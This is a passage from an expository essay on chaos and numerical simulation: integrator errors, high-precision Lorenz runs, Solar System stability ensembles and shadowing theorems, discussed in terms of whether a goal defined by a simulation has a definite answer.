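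Rein and Tamayo (2015), in *WHFast*, rewrote a widely used planetary integrator to remove such biases, which ordinary code can introduce. For example, a program that computes (2/3) × x repeats the same error because it uses the same rounded value of 2/3 every time, while (2 × x)/3 rounds differently for different x. Hippke (2026), in *Mean-element Parareal*, ran 16 simulations of the Solar System for a billion years each. Their energy errors still followed Brouwer's law and came to a few parts in 100 billion, although rounding alone makes the planets' computed positions unreliable within about 100 million years.

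### Symplectic integrators

This combination of accurate energy and wrong positions is typical of the integrators that astronomers use. A weight on a spring, which is not chaotic, is enough to show how it arises. In suitable units its position x and velocity v obey dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −x, and its energy is (x² + v²)/2. The simplest integrator, Euler's method, calculates both changes from the old values:

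new x = x + hv, new v = v − hx.

Each step multiplies the energy by exactly 1 + h². With h = 0.1, the energy is about 21,000 times too large after 1,000 steps, or 16 full swings. If we instead update the velocity first and use the new velocity to update the position, the energy of a weight that starts at rest stays within about 5% of its starting value, however long the simulation runs.

The second method is the simplest symplectic integrator. Symplectic integrators are made for Hamiltonian systems, whose equations of motion all follow from one function, the Hamiltonian, which usually equals the total energy. They preserve a geometric property of the exact motion. For the spring, this property is the area of a patch of starting states in the plane of x and v. The patch may change shape as it moves, but its area stays the same. Euler's method enlarges the patch at every step.

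For planets, the usual choice is the Wisdom–Holman map, which dates from 1991. It relies on the fact that the Sun's pull on a planet is far stronger than the pull of the other planets. If the planets did not attract one another, each would follow an ellipse that Newton's theory gives exactly, so only their small mutual tugs need approximating. Each step has three parts:

1. Every planet drifts along its own ellipse for half a step.
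2. The tugs of the other planets, added up over the whole step, change its velocity in a single kick while its position stays fixed.
3. It drifts along its new ellipse for another half step.

The energy error of a step of length h is roughly proportional to h² times the ratio of the planets' masses to the Sun's. That ratio is small, about a thousandth for Jupiter, so the steps can be long. Hippke used six-day steps, although Mercury orbits the Sun in 88 days.

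### The right answer to a slightly different question

In the spring example, the symplectic method keeps x² + v² − hxv exactly constant. The computed weight therefore behaves like a weight on a slightly different spring, whose energy includes the extra term −hxv. Its energy doesn't grow over time, but it swings a little too fast. With h = 0.1, it is half a swing ahead of the true weight after about 1,200 swings, so it is on the opposite side even though its energy is still within 5% of the correct value.

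Backward error analysis applies this idea to integrators in general. The analyst looks for a nearby equation that the computed path solves, rather than measuring how far the path lies from the exact solution of the original equation. For a symplectic integrator, this nearby equation also comes from a Hamiltonian. Corless works out this Hamiltonian for the leapfrog method, a drift-kick-drift scheme like the Wisdom–Holman map. It is the original Hamiltonian plus terms proportional to h², h⁴, and so on.

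*Backward error analysis for matrix discretizations of 2-D Euler equations* (2026) explains that this infinite series generally does not converge, so the nearby equation may not strictly exist. But if we cut the series off at the best place, the remaining error is exponentially small, and the altered energy stays almost constant for exponentially long times. In practice, round-off makes this altered energy drift more than the remaining truncation error does. *Symplectic integration of learned Hamiltonian systems* (2021) states that if a symplectic integrator is of order p and the motion stays bounded, the error in the true energy stays within a band whose width is proportional to h^p. With a typical non-symplectic method, the error grows in proportion to t × h^p.

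*A Conjecture about Molecular Dynamics* points out that the computed path conserves the altered system's energy for a long time but stays close to that system's exact path only for a short time. Chaos separates these two paths as it does any others.

If the step is too large, the equation that the method effectively solves is no longer close to the original. Corless ran the leapfrog method on the Hénon–Heiles model, a simplified description of a star moving in a galaxy. With a step of 1.175, the motion was orderly and the energy nearly constant. With a step of about 1.234, the orbit looked chaotic, and with 1.266 it was orderly again. This was numerical chaos, caused by the step size rather than the equations. It could be detected from the energy, which sometimes varied by twice its starting value.

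The Lorenz system is not Hamiltonian, but a simpler analysis applies to it. For each of the two runs that had no digit in common at t = 50, Corless drew a smooth curve through the computed points, substituted it into the equations and measured what was left over, called the residual. The residual never exceeded 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ in the first run and 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ in the second. Each curve is therefore an exact solution of the Lorenz equations with a small, varying disturbance added.

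If the equations are only a rough model, a disturbance of one part in ten thousand may be much smaller than what the model already leaves out, and neither run is worse than the other. But if whoever defines a goal by a simulation has specified the exact equations, the undisturbed equations fix the answer, and a small residual does not show that a run's answer is correct. The first coordinate was positive in one of Corless's runs and negative in the other, so at least one of them has the wrong sign.

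### Thousands of digits

To get the sign right, we need more digits and a better integrator. The mathematician Shijun Liao developed a procedure called Clean Numerical Simulation for this purpose. It uses a Taylor series to calculate the next state from the present rates of change, the rates at which those rates change, and so on, for as many terms as the user chooses. More terms reduce the truncation error, and more digits reduce the round-off error. The user increases both until further increases no longer change the result up to the required time.

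Liao and Wang (2013), in *On the mathematically reliable long-term simulation of chaotic solutions of Lorenz equation*, simulated the Lorenz system to t = 10,000 in this way, using 3,500 terms and 4,180 digits. The run took about nine days on 1,200 processors. For λ = 0.906, the digit formula gives a minimum of about 3,930 digits, so they carried about 6% more than the minimum. A second run with 3,600 terms and 4,515 digits confirmed the result. The first coordinate at t = 10,000 is −15.8173, so a goal that depends on whether this coordinate is positive has a known answer, which is no.

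Hristov, Hristova and colleagues (2021), in *On the efficient parallel computing of long term reliable trajectories*, reached t = 11,000 using 4,566 digits; the formula gives about 4,330. The computation took about ten days on only 256 processor cores.

Agreement between two runs is strong evidence but not proof, because both could share a fault. Kehlet and Logg, who reached t = 1,000 with a different kind of integrator and 420 digits, say agreement alone is not enough. They combine it with a mathematical bound on the error, which they evaluate numerically.

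The computation needed rises steeply with the length of the simulation, T, though not exponentially. In Hristov and colleagues' method, the number of multiplications per step grows with the square of the number of terms. The numbers of terms, digits and steps all grow roughly in proportion to T. Even with the fastest ways of multiplying long numbers, the total work therefore grows at least as fast as T⁴, so a run ten times as long takes at least 10,000 times the work.

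The 160 million digits needed for a million years with a Lyapunov time of one day take up only about 66 megabytes per variable. A model with a hundred trillion variables would need nearly 7 × 10²¹ bytes to store a single state. No existing computer could run it, but Christiano's definition assumes unlimited memory and time. If the starting state is specified exactly, chaos increases the computation needed to find the trajectory, but the trajectory remains computable.

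### When the start is measured

Carrying more digits does not extend the horizon if the starting state comes from a measurement, as with the fish in the lake. If the measurement error is 10⁻¹⁰, the horizon for the Lorenz system is about t = 25.

Liao and Wang tested this with starting points that differed by 10⁻²⁰ in one coordinate. They computed with 1,000 digits, so round-off did not affect the result. The trajectories separated at about t = 51, as the horizon formula predicts. Liao and Wang compare the initial difference with the random temperature fluctuations in a cube of air ten kilometres wide, which are about 10⁻¹⁹ of the temperature itself. A run to t = 10,000 needs a starting state accurate to 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰, and they conclude that no physical state is defined so precisely.

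The comparison is a little strained, because the Lorenz equations leave out effects far larger than thermal noise. Liao and Wang acknowledge this problem and note that it does not arise for bodies moving under gravity, because the law of gravity is very accurate.

Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, simulated three equal masses that start at rest and fall towards one another. The bodies usually pass close to each other many times before one escapes and leaves the other two orbiting each other. Newton's laws work equally well backwards, so an accurate simulation should return to its start when reversed. The researchers ran each system until a body escaped, reversed all the velocities, and checked whether the bodies returned to their starting positions to within about a thousandth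 of a unit. If they didn't, the researchers repeated the run with a smaller error tolerance. They tested 1,212 starting arrangements, using tolerances from 10⁻⁶ down to 10⁻⁷⁰ and arithmetic carried to about 300 digits.

At roughly double precision, half of the systems failed the reversibility test. Every ten extra digits of accuracy about halved the number of failures, and at 10⁻⁷⁰ only about 1% of the systems still failed. Small errors grew by very different amounts from different starting arrangements, so the digits needed for all of them cannot be calculated from one value of λ and one duration. A program that works in whole numbers can pass the test while being inaccurate, because it can be perfectly reversible by design. The program used here has no such built-in reversibility, so passing is some evidence that its results are accurate.

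Boekholt and colleagues then applied the result to three black holes, each with a million times the Sun's mass, about one parsec (3.3 light years) apart. Many physicists doubt that distance has its ordinary meaning below the Planck length, which is roughly 10⁻³⁵ metres. A parsec is about 10⁵¹ Planck lengths, so an accuracy of 10⁻⁵¹ corresponds to an error of about one Planck length. At that accuracy, the fitted curve still gives a failure rate of about 5%. Boekholt and colleagues conclude that up to 5% of such triples with no overall rotation are "fundamentally unpredictable".

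The conclusion is about black holes, whose positions may not be physically defined that precisely. A simulation has no shortest length, and the researchers' own runs went well below this scale. A goal that specifies the three starting positions as exact decimals also determines which body escapes, if one does.

Some starting states do not need such accuracy. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) describes runs from three-body starting positions that differ by as little as 1/320 of a Planck length. Even at that scale, it reports regular regions, where small changes do not alter the outcome, next to chaotic ones. A measured starting state can be accurate enough if the whole range of measurement error lies inside a regular region.

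Christiano's H is a program with an exact starting state, but that state is based on a brain scan. Computing with more digits cannot correct errors in the scan.

### Identical runs on different machines

Another way to fix a program's output, which takes less computation, is to make sure that everyone who runs the program gets the same result down to the last binary digit. This is called bitwise reproducibility, and it is harder to achieve than it sounds. *A new paradigm for reproducing and analyzing N-body simulations of planetary systems* (Rein and Tamayo, 2017) explains why the same source code and starting state can lead to a collision between planets on one computer and not on another. The IEEE 754 standard for computer arithmetic guarantees identical results for addition, multiplication and a few other operations, but not for sines, cosines or general powers. Compilers may also rearrange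 a formula, and a starting state saved as decimal text may lose its last digits.

Outputting the planets' positions partway through a simulation can change the rest of it. To save time, the Wisdom–Holman map normally merges the half drift at the end of one step with the half drift at the start of the next. To output positions between these two halves, the program has to do them separately, and they round differently from one whole drift. Rein and Tamayo's software avoids this by calculating the requested positions, discarding them after output, and continuing from the stored state. It also replaces the unreliable functions with its own series and keeps the starting state in binary. It saves a snapshot of about 500 bytes every 50,000 simulated years, from which anyone can recreate any later moment exactly.

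A goal defined by such a program has one output, which anybody with enough time can check. The output can still be wrong as a solution of the equations, and every computer will then give the same wrong answer. The extreme case is the doubling rule, whose computed trajectory from 0.3 collapsed to 0. A binary computer applies this rule without truncation or round-off error, yet Ah-Weng and Coveney found in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision* (2026) that all of the roughly one billion single-precision numbers between 0 and 1 reach 0 within 149 steps.

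Agreement between different programs is better evidence that a computed trajectory is accurate. Hristov and colleagues used a variable step size, whereas Liao and Wang had used a fixed one, and they also used a different computer and a different number of digits. The rounding errors in the two calculations were unrelated, but Hristov and colleagues reproduced Liao and Wang's published table of positions up to t = 10,000.

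## How far ahead is the Solar System's path determined?

The Solar System is a more demanding example than the Lorenz equations because a simulation of it is meant to describe something real. Astronomers know the law of gravity very accurately and have measured the planets' positions well. For a long time the motion also seemed regular, because Laplace and Lagrange had proved that, to a first approximation, the planets' orbits vary only in repeating cycles.

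Henri Poincaré found the first sign of chaos in orbital motion around 1890. *The simplest complexity* (Kol, 2025) recounts how he studied a very light body moving under the gravity of two heavier ones. He followed small deviations from its periodic orbits and found that some of them grew by a constant factor on every circuit. This did not show that the planets themselves are chaotic, and nobody could test that until computers could simulate their motion over hundreds of millions of years.

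### From Pluto to the inner planets

Sussman and Wisdom (1988), in *Numerical Evidence that the Motion of Pluto is Chaotic*, simulated the outer planets for 845 million years on the Digital Orrery, a computer built for this kind of problem. They gave Pluto no mass and left out the inner planets, general relativity and the Sun's gradual loss of mass. Alongside Pluto they followed a cloud of test Plutos with slightly different starting states. The gaps between these grew by a factor of e about every 20 million years. The growth stopped when two Plutos were on opposite sides of the Sun, about 80 astronomical units apart. (One astronomical unit is the Earth's average distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres.)

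To test whether numerical errors had caused the spread, Sussman and Wisdom also simulated a cloud of Plutos with only the Sun present. The gaps between them grew as the 3/2 power of time, as they had at the beginning of the full simulation. Numerical error therefore explained the early growth but not the exponential growth that followed. In the first half of the long run, they had reset the gap to a small value every 275,000 years, which was too often for the exponential growth to take over. The resulting Lyapunov exponent was about four times too large, so they used only the second half.

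The astronomer Jacques Laskar found much faster chaos among the inner planets. In *A numerical experiment on the chaotic behaviour of the Solar System* (1989), he followed the eight main planets 200 million years into the past. His equations averaged over the planets' trips around the Sun, so they tracked only the slow changes in the shape, tilt and direction of each orbit. The Lyapunov time was about 5 million years. He concluded that the orbits of the inner planets, including Earth's, become unpredictable within a few tens of millions of years.

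In *Chaotic Evolution of the Solar System*, Sussman and Wisdom (1992) simulated the entire planetary system for nearly 100 million years and found a Lyapunov time of about 4 million years. *Marginal stability and chaos in the solar system* reports that they used a symplectic integrator that could take steps of 7.2 days. The giant planets' motion was also chaotic when they were simulated alone, but some small changes to the model made it regular.

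### A thousand Lyapunov times

With a Lyapunov time of 5 million years, an error grows tenfold about every 11.5 million years. If it keeps growing at that rate, the time it takes to reach one astronomical unit depends only weakly on its starting size:

| Error in a starting position | Time to reach one astronomical unit |
|---|---|
| 1 kilometre | 94 million years |
| 1 metre | 129 million years |
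| 1 millimetre | 163 million years |
| 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom | 244 million years |
| 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, the Planck length | about 530 million years |

The Sun has about 5 billion years left before it becomes a red giant. That is 1,000 Lyapunov times, in which an error would grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴. To predict the Earth's position to within one astronomical unit at the end of that period, we would need to know its position today to about 10⁻⁴²³ metres, which no measurement could achieve.

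An exactly specified simulation needs about 434 digits to compute the path over the same 5 billion years, only about a tenth as many as Liao and Wang used for the Lorenz system. A finite calculation could therefore find the path, but it would be very slow. It would take about 300 billion six-day steps, and an integrator accurate to hundreds of digits would have to do far more work in each step.

### Why the growth is not constant

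These figures assume that the error always grows at the same rate. Batygin and Laughlin (2008) point out in *On the Dynamical Stability of the Solar System* that the exponential law holds only while the gap is small. The factor of 10⁴³⁴ therefore shows how small the initial error must be, and no real gap between two planets grows that much.

The rate at which errors grow also varies. *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System* (Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar, 2023) discusses more than 1,000 simulated futures of the inner planets, all from nearly the same start. After 5 billion years, the most common Lyapunov time was about 4 million years. Very few runs had one below 2 million years, and about 1% had one above 10 million. The spread did not narrow as the runs went on. With a constant Lyapunov time of 2 million years, a millimetre would grow to an astronomical unit in 65 million years, and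 with one of 10 million years it would take 326 million. The number of digits needed for 5 billion years would be about 1,086 in the first case and 217 in the second.

Strictly defined, a Lyapunov exponent is an average over infinite time. Mogavero and colleagues note that this average need not exist for the planets, since some of them may collide.

Errors also grow faster in some quantities than in others. In systems like this one, nearby trajectories separate mostly in angles, such as the direction of an orbit's long axis, while the orbits' shapes and tilts change much more slowly. Mogavero and colleagues estimate that Mercury's orbit has a half-life of 30 to 40 billion years, thousands of times its Lyapunov time. They attribute this stability partly to combinations of orbital quantities that are almost conserved because only weak effects can change them. A readout that depends on an orbit's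 shape may therefore have the same answer in nearly every run long after the planets' positions have become unpredictable.

### 2,501 possible futures

A single long simulation gives little evidence about whether the planets are safe. Batygin and Laughlin ran one for 20 billion years, using Newton's laws alone, and the orbits changed only slightly. They then used Laskar's method to search for unstable orbits. After 500 million years, they made five copies of the system, moved the Earth by 150 metres in four of them, and ran all five for another 500 million years. They kept the copy in which Mercury's orbit became most elongated and repeated the process. Mars was thrown out of the Solar System before Mercury collided with Venus at about 862 million years. When they moved the Earth by 15 metres instead, Mercury fell into the Sun after 1.26 billion years.

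Moving the Earth by 150 metres 500 million years from now is equivalent to moving it by about 10⁻⁴² metres today. Each altered copy is therefore as consistent with present observations as the original. The search shows that such disasters are possible, but not how likely they are, because it picks the most dangerous branch each time.

To estimate the probability, Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau ran 2,501 simulations of the next 5 billion years, including general relativity and the effect of the Moon. Neighbouring runs started with Mercury orbits that differed in size by 0.38 millimetres (Zeebe, *Dynamic stability of the Solar System*, 2014). The whole set spanned only 95 centimetres, well within the uncertainty of the measurements. Each run took nearly four months, and the project used 7 million hours of processor time, according to *Mercury, Mars, Venus and the Earth* (2009), an account from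 Laskar's institute in Paris, IMCCE.

In about 1% of the runs, Mercury's eccentricity rose sharply. Eccentricity measures how elongated an orbit is, from 0 for a circle to nearly 1 for a long, thin ellipse. Mercury's is now about 0.21. If it rises far enough, Mercury can hit Venus or the Sun. The news report *Earth-Venus smash-up possible in 3.5 billion years* (2009) counts 25 runs that ended in a severely disrupted Solar System. Science News' *Solar system's future could be bumpy* describes one in which Mercury hits Venus in about 1.76 billion years and three in which it falls into the Sun.

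In another run, Mars passed within 800 kilometres of the Earth about 3.34 billion years from now. Laskar and Gastineau made 201 further runs from around that time, each with a slightly different path for Mars. These small differences changed which planets were destroyed, even though the system was already unstable. IMCCE reports that Mars was ejected in five of the runs and that the other 196 ended in a collision within 100 million years. Mars hit the Earth in 29, Venus hit it in 18, and Mercury hit it in one.

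By the five-million-year rule, a gap of 0.38 millimetres grows to one astronomical unit in about 168 million years, so neighbouring runs behave like separate samples of the possible outcomes for most of the 5 billion years. Zeebe saw no pattern in Mercury's eccentricity between neighbouring runs in his own, smaller sets. The 1% figure describes the whole ensemble, and it depends somewhat on the integrator.

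### Asteroids and the shape of the Sun

The result also depends on which bodies and forces the simulation includes. General relativity is a small correction to Newton's laws, but over billions of years it makes Mercury's orbit considerably more stable. Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly turns, and if the rate of turning comes close to a particular frequency set by Jupiter, Jupiter's pulls add up instead of cancelling, and the orbit's eccentricity can rise sharply. Zeebe notes that general relativity speeds up the turning by about 0.43 arcseconds (0.00012 degrees) a year, which keeps Mercury further from this resonance.

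Asteroids and the Sun's shape have even smaller effects. All the asteroids together have a little over a billionth of the Sun's mass. The Sun is slightly flattened, and its quadrupole moment, J₂, measures how much this alters its gravity. Recent estimates of J₂ range from about 1.8 to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. The best current simulations agree with one another for the past 50 million years. Zeebe and Kocken (2025), in *Reduced solar quadrupole moment compensates for lack of asteroids*, ran 256 simulations of the past 100 million years with different values of J₂ and different asteroids, and some gave a clearly different history of the Earth's orbit before about 52 million years ago.

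Zeebe and Kocken compared each version with a reference solution that geological evidence supports back to 58 million years ago. The reference solution includes only ten asteroids and uses a J₂ of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, which is too low. Over tens of millions of years, the effects of more asteroid mass and a larger J₂ on the inner planets largely cancelled, although simple theory suggests that both should push an orbit in the same direction. When they made the ten asteroids 80% heavier to stand in for the missing ones, a J₂ of about 1.81 × 10⁻⁷ reproduced the reference solution almost exactly. The reference solution had matched the evidence because its missing asteroid mass and low J₂ offset each other.

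Better measurements of the planets alone would not solve this problem. Zeebe and Kocken call attempts to refine the starting positions "futile" unless the model's treatment of asteroids also improves. Including 300 asteroids in full would take more than 100 days of computing for each 100 million years simulated.

Asteroids can also disturb one another, and their motion is much more chaotic than that of the planets. In lecture slides, Laskar (2011) put the limit of prediction at 60 million years once a model includes these interactions. Beyond that limit, a tenfold improvement in accuracy gains only about 50,000 years. For example, cutting the initial error from 15 metres to 15 millimetres extends the prediction from 60 million years to just 60.15 million.

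If each additional digit gains only 50,000 years, an exact simulation of 5 billion years would need about 100,000 digits instead of the 434 estimated earlier. Adding a few interacting asteroids to the specification would therefore make its output far harder to calculate.

### Passing stars

The planets' future paths also depend on passing stars, which even a complete list of the Sun's planets and asteroids leaves out. Kaib and Raymond (2025), in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, estimate that about 19 stars come within one parsec of the Sun every million years. Nearly all of them have little effect, but a rare close encounter can rearrange the planets' orbits.

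Kaib and Raymond ran 1,000 simulations of the next 5 billion years, each with its own random series of passing stars. Five lost at least one planet, compared with one in a control set where the stars' masses were cut to a thousandth. These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate, so they also studied encounters so strong that one has only a 5% chance of occurring in that time. In 2,000 simulations with such an encounter, about 11.3% lost a planet. Multiplying the two percentages gives a probability of 0.56% that a passing star will destabilise the planets. Earlier studies of an isolated Solar System had put the risk at 0.8 to 1%, so passing stars raise it by roughly 50 to 80%.

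Passing stars also change what is likely to happen and when. In an isolated Solar System, the danger comes mostly near the end of the 5 billion years, and usually only Mercury is lost. A destructive star is about equally likely to arrive at any time, and when one does cause losses, half the time more than one planet is lost. Earlier simulations had found Pluto completely stable over this period, but Kaib and Raymond's simulations with passing stars ejected it about 4% of the time.

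In 2024, Kaib and Raymond suggested that a star called HD 7977, which passed the Sun about 2.8 million years ago, might alter reconstructions of the Earth's orbit from before about 50 million years ago. Zeebe and Hernandez (2025) tested this with a more complete model in *No influence of passing stars on paleoclimate reconstructions*. In 383 of their 384 simulations with random passing stars, the Earth's orbit stayed practically the same as in the reference solution for at least the past 56 million years. In the other simulation, a star passed at 699 astronomical units, and there is no evidence that this happened. Even if HD 7977 came as close as 3,900 astronomical units, which has a probability of about 5%, the orbit would differ from the reference solution only before about 70 million years ago.

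Zeebe and Hernandez attribute the disagreement to the earlier model leaving out the Moon and J₂. Without these, small disturbances from a star or a different starting position changed the Earth's orbit noticeably sooner. Studies that cover billions of years tend to use simplified models, and Zeebe and Hernandez leave open whether more complete models would change those studies' results.

### Evidence in the rocks

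Calculation alone gives a reliable history of the Earth's orbit for about 50 million years. Geologists can extend this history because changes in the orbit affect the climate, and the climate leaves traces in layers of rock. The eccentricity of the Earth's orbit rises and falls in a cycle of about 100,000 years. The strength of this cycle varies, and at present it becomes weak roughly every 2.4 million years. Zeebe and Hernandez describe how to find these weak intervals in the rock record and use them to choose between simulations.

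Two simulations that agree for the past 50 million years may put an earlier weak interval at different dates. In the reference solution, for example, weak intervals occur about 69, 70.5 and 72 million years ago. The simulation with a close passage of HD 7977 has the first two, but its 100,000-year cycle is strong 72 million years ago. Rocks of that age could in principle rule out one of the simulations. In practice, comparing simulations with rocks has extended the reliable history to 58 million years ago.

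This is enough to include the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, a sudden warming 56 million years ago. The geological data indicate that it began when the eccentricity of Earth's orbit was near a maximum.

Chaos also works backwards. A small change in the present state or in the model leads to a large difference in the distant past, so evidence from rocks can rule out some possible present states. By the five-million-year rule, the extra 8 million years are equivalent to roughly a fivefold improvement in our knowledge of the starting state, if the model is otherwise complete. Before 58 million years ago, many different histories still fit the evidence, and there is no comparable record of the future.

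### Does Mercury survive?

Suppose a goal assigns utility 1 if Mercury is still orbiting the Sun in 5 billion years, and 0 otherwise. If the goal's author specifies the simulation exactly, including what counts as survival, the goal will normally have one answer, but an ordinary double-precision run may not find it.

If the author instead means the real Solar System, the available measurements do not determine the answer. The starting positions in Laskar and Gastineau's runs were all within a metre of one another, yet Mercury was lost in some runs and survived in most. The author would also have to decide whether to include asteroids and passing stars. A goal that left out the stars would still be definite, but it would be about an isolated Solar System, in which Mercury is less likely to be lost.

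This readout is still much less sensitive than one that depends on which side of the Sun Mercury will be on. Changing Mercury's starting position by a millimetre would make its final position unpredictable, but in about 99 cases out of 100 the utility would still be 1. That proportion depends on the deadline. If the simulation ignores the Sun's ageing and runs for 35 billion years, Mercury's half-life implies that its chance of survival is only about one in two.

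## Do shadowing theorems rescue a computed trajectory?

Rounding errors make the planets' computed positions wrong long before the end of a 5-billion-year run, so for most of that time each of Laskar and Gastineau's simulations was far from the exact trajectory from its stated starting point. It may still have been close to another exact trajectory, called a shadow, on which the planets started in very slightly different places. A simulation that has a shadow shows something the planets could have done under the specified laws, though not from the stated starting point.

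Hayes and Jackson's *A Fast Shadowing Algorithm for High Dimensional ODE Systems* defines shadowing precisely. A computed trajectory is a pseudo-orbit with noise δ if it departs from the exact law by less than δ at every step. An exact trajectory shadows it within ε if it stays less than ε away at every step. A glitch is a point beyond which no exact trajectory stays that close.

Shadowing keeps the law and alters the starting point, while backward error analysis does the reverse. Corless recommends shadowing when the law is known very well but the initial conditions are not, which is roughly the case for the planets.

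### A proof for the doubling map

For the doubling rule, it takes only a few lines to prove that every pseudo-orbit has a shadow. Suppose a computer makes an error e(n) at step n, so that

y(n+1) = 2y(n) + e(n),

and no error is larger than δ. As before, we subtract 1 when the result reaches 1, which amounts to placing the numbers on a circle where 0 and 1 are the same point. Now define a corrected trajectory:

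x(n) = y(n) + e(n)/2 + e(n+1)/4 + e(n+2)/8 + …

Doubling it gives

2x(n) = 2y(n) + e(n) + e(n+1)/2 + e(n+2)/4 + …

The first two terms on the right add up to y(n+1), and the rest is the correction for step n+1. So 2x(n) = x(n+1), and the corrected trajectory obeys the rule exactly. Its distance from the computed one is at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ at every step, however long the run.

For example, suppose the computer starts at 0.3 and makes errors of +0.001 and −0.001 in its first two steps. It gets 0.601 and 0.201 instead of 0.6 and 0.2. The shadow starts at 0.3 + 0.0005 − 0.00025 = 0.30025, and goes to 0.6005 and then 0.201. If the computer makes no more errors, the run and its shadow are identical from then on. After the first two steps, the exact trajectory from 0.3 is 0.001 away from the run, and this gap doubles at each step.

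The correction at each step depends only on the error made at that step and on later errors, and errors far in the future hardly affect it. A tiny change to the starting point is enough to offset those distant errors, because the rule magnifies the change over the steps in between. The shadow's starting point therefore depends on errors the computer makes later in the run, so nobody can specify it beforehand. A computer that rounds differently will follow a different shadow.

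In *On the probability of finding a nonphysical solution through shadowing*, Chandramoorthy and Wang (2020) find shadows for simple maps by working backwards from the last computed value. Each value has two possible predecessors, and they choose the one in the same half of the interval as the computed trajectory at that step. Discrepancies shrink in the backward direction.

### Uniform hyperbolicity

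The doubling rule stretches every small gap, but most systems stretch gaps in some directions and shrink them in others. A system is uniformly hyperbolic if the directions at every state split into unstable ones, in which small gaps grow at least at a fixed exponential rate, and stable ones, in which they shrink at least at a fixed exponential rate. The motion must also carry unstable directions into unstable ones and stable directions into stable ones, and the angle between the two kinds must stay above a fixed minimum.

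Dmitri Anosov (1967) and Rufus Bowen (1975) proved that pseudo-orbits of such systems have shadows. According to the shadowing lemma, for every distance ε there is a noise level δ such that every pseudo-orbit with noise below δ has a shadow within ε, however long the run is.

The method used for the doubling map also explains the general case. We split each error into a part along the unstable direction and a part along the stable direction. Corrections in the unstable direction depend on later errors, so we calculate them backwards from the end of the run. In the stable direction, they depend on earlier errors, whose effects fade, so we calculate them forwards from the beginning. The condition on the angle is necessary because, if the two directions were almost parallel, a small error could split into two large parts that nearly cancelled, and the corrections would be large too.

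Hayes and Jackson describe an algorithm called refinement that does this. It estimates the error at each step with a more accurate integrator, corrects the whole trajectory, and repeats until the remaining errors are close to machine precision. The result is good evidence that an exact shadow exists, but it isn't a proof.

A computed trajectory can lack a shadow even when the system is not chaotic. Suppose a simulated body moves in a straight line at constant speed, and one rounding error makes it slightly faster. Every exact trajectory has a single speed, so none can stay close to the computed one both before and after the error. Shadowing fails because the system has neither a stable direction, in which the error would fade, nor an unstable direction, in which a slightly different starting point could compensate for it.

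Mathematicians usually deal with this kind of drift by letting the shadow run slightly ahead of or behind the simulation. For the Lorenz equations, this allowance let them find shadows about ten thousand times longer. But it could matter to a simulation-defined goal, because a readout at a fixed time would correspond to a slightly different point on the shadow's path.

### Ten million steps

The logistic map is not uniformly hyperbolic, because its curve is flat at x = 1/2, where the map shrinks small gaps almost to nothing. Hammel, Yorke and Grebogi (1987), in *Do numerical orbits of chaotic dynamical processes represent true orbits?*, tested whether its computed trajectories still have shadows. They used a factor of 3.8 instead of 4, started at 0.4, and ran the map for ten million steps on a Cray X-MP supercomputer. As usual, rounding errors soon carried the run away from the exact trajectory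 that starts at 0.4, but Hammel and colleagues proved that another exact trajectory stays within 10⁻⁸ of the run for all ten million steps. They found similar shadows for the Hénon map, a chaotic map in two dimensions.

Grebogi, Hammel and colleagues (1990) later developed a rigorous procedure that combines refinement with containment. In containment, they surround each computed state with a small region and check that the law stretches each region right across the next. If it does, at least one exact trajectory passes through all the regions.

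Hammel and colleagues conjectured that a chaotic run with noise δ typically has a shadow within √δ for about 1/√δ steps. A rough calculation for the logistic map shows where the square root comes from. With a factor of 3.8, the map has a maximum value of 0.95, at x = 1/2. If a computed value lands within δ of this maximum, a rounding error can push it above 0.95, which no exact trajectory can reach. The map is a parabola, so a value lands that close to the maximum only when the previous value is within about √(δ/3.8) of 1/2. For δ = 10⁻¹⁵, this window is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ wide, so the trajectory should hit it about once in 30 million steps.

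Silva and colleagues (2016), in *Does the shadowing property hold for modern computers?*, questioned the ten-million-step result because they found errors above 10⁻⁸ in fewer than 100 steps of the logistic map on a modern computer. But they measured these errors by comparing several pseudo-orbits with one another. Chaos would separate the pseudo-orbits even if each stayed close to its own true orbit, so the test does not contradict the theorem.

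Small changes in a system's law can determine whether it has shadows. A tent map is a chaotic map whose graph rises in one straight line and falls in another, equally steep. Coven, Kan and Yorke (1988), in *Pseudo-Orbit Shadowing in the Family of Tent Maps*, studied those with slopes between √2 and 2. For almost every slope, all pseudo-orbits with small enough errors have shadows, but there are exceptions arbitrarily close to any slope in this range. Even for the exceptional slopes, every such pseudo-orbit is close to an exact trajectory of a tent map with a perhaps slightly larger slope. That would be enough if the slope were known only roughly, but not if the goal specified it exactly.

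### Why shadows end

*Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science* (2020) describes two ways a system can fail to be hyperbolic. The first is a tangency, where the angle between the stable and unstable directions shrinks to zero. The flat top of the logistic map is the one-dimensional counterpart. Tangencies cause glitches, but a trajectory may rarely come close enough to a tangency to cause one, which is why the logistic map can have shadows for millions of steps.

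The second, unstable dimension variability, is more serious. The number of unstable directions changes along the trajectory, so gaps start to grow in a direction where they used to shrink.

To see why this prevents shadowing, imagine a system about one unit across, with a direction in which gaps halve at every step in one region and double at every step in another. In the first region, fresh rounding errors keep the simulation about 10⁻¹⁶ off course in this direction. This offset starts to double when the simulation enters the second region, so an exact trajectory can stay close only if it has nearly the same offset at the crossing. But an exact trajectory has no rounding errors, so its offset halves at every step in the first region. If the simulation spent 40 steps there, the exact trajectory must have entered with an offset of about 10⁻⁴, which is possible. If it spent 60 steps there,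 the offset would have been over 100 units, which is impossible in a system one unit across. So no exact trajectory can stay close to the simulation through a long stay in both regions.

In *An open set of maps for which every point is absolutely nonshadowable*, Yuan and Yorke (2000) proved that shadowing can fail throughout a system. The systems they considered have a trajectory that passes arbitrarily close to two fixed points, one with a single unstable direction and the other with two. One direction must also expand more than any other. Shadowing still fails after any small enough change to such a system's equations, so the failure doesn't depend on their exact form.

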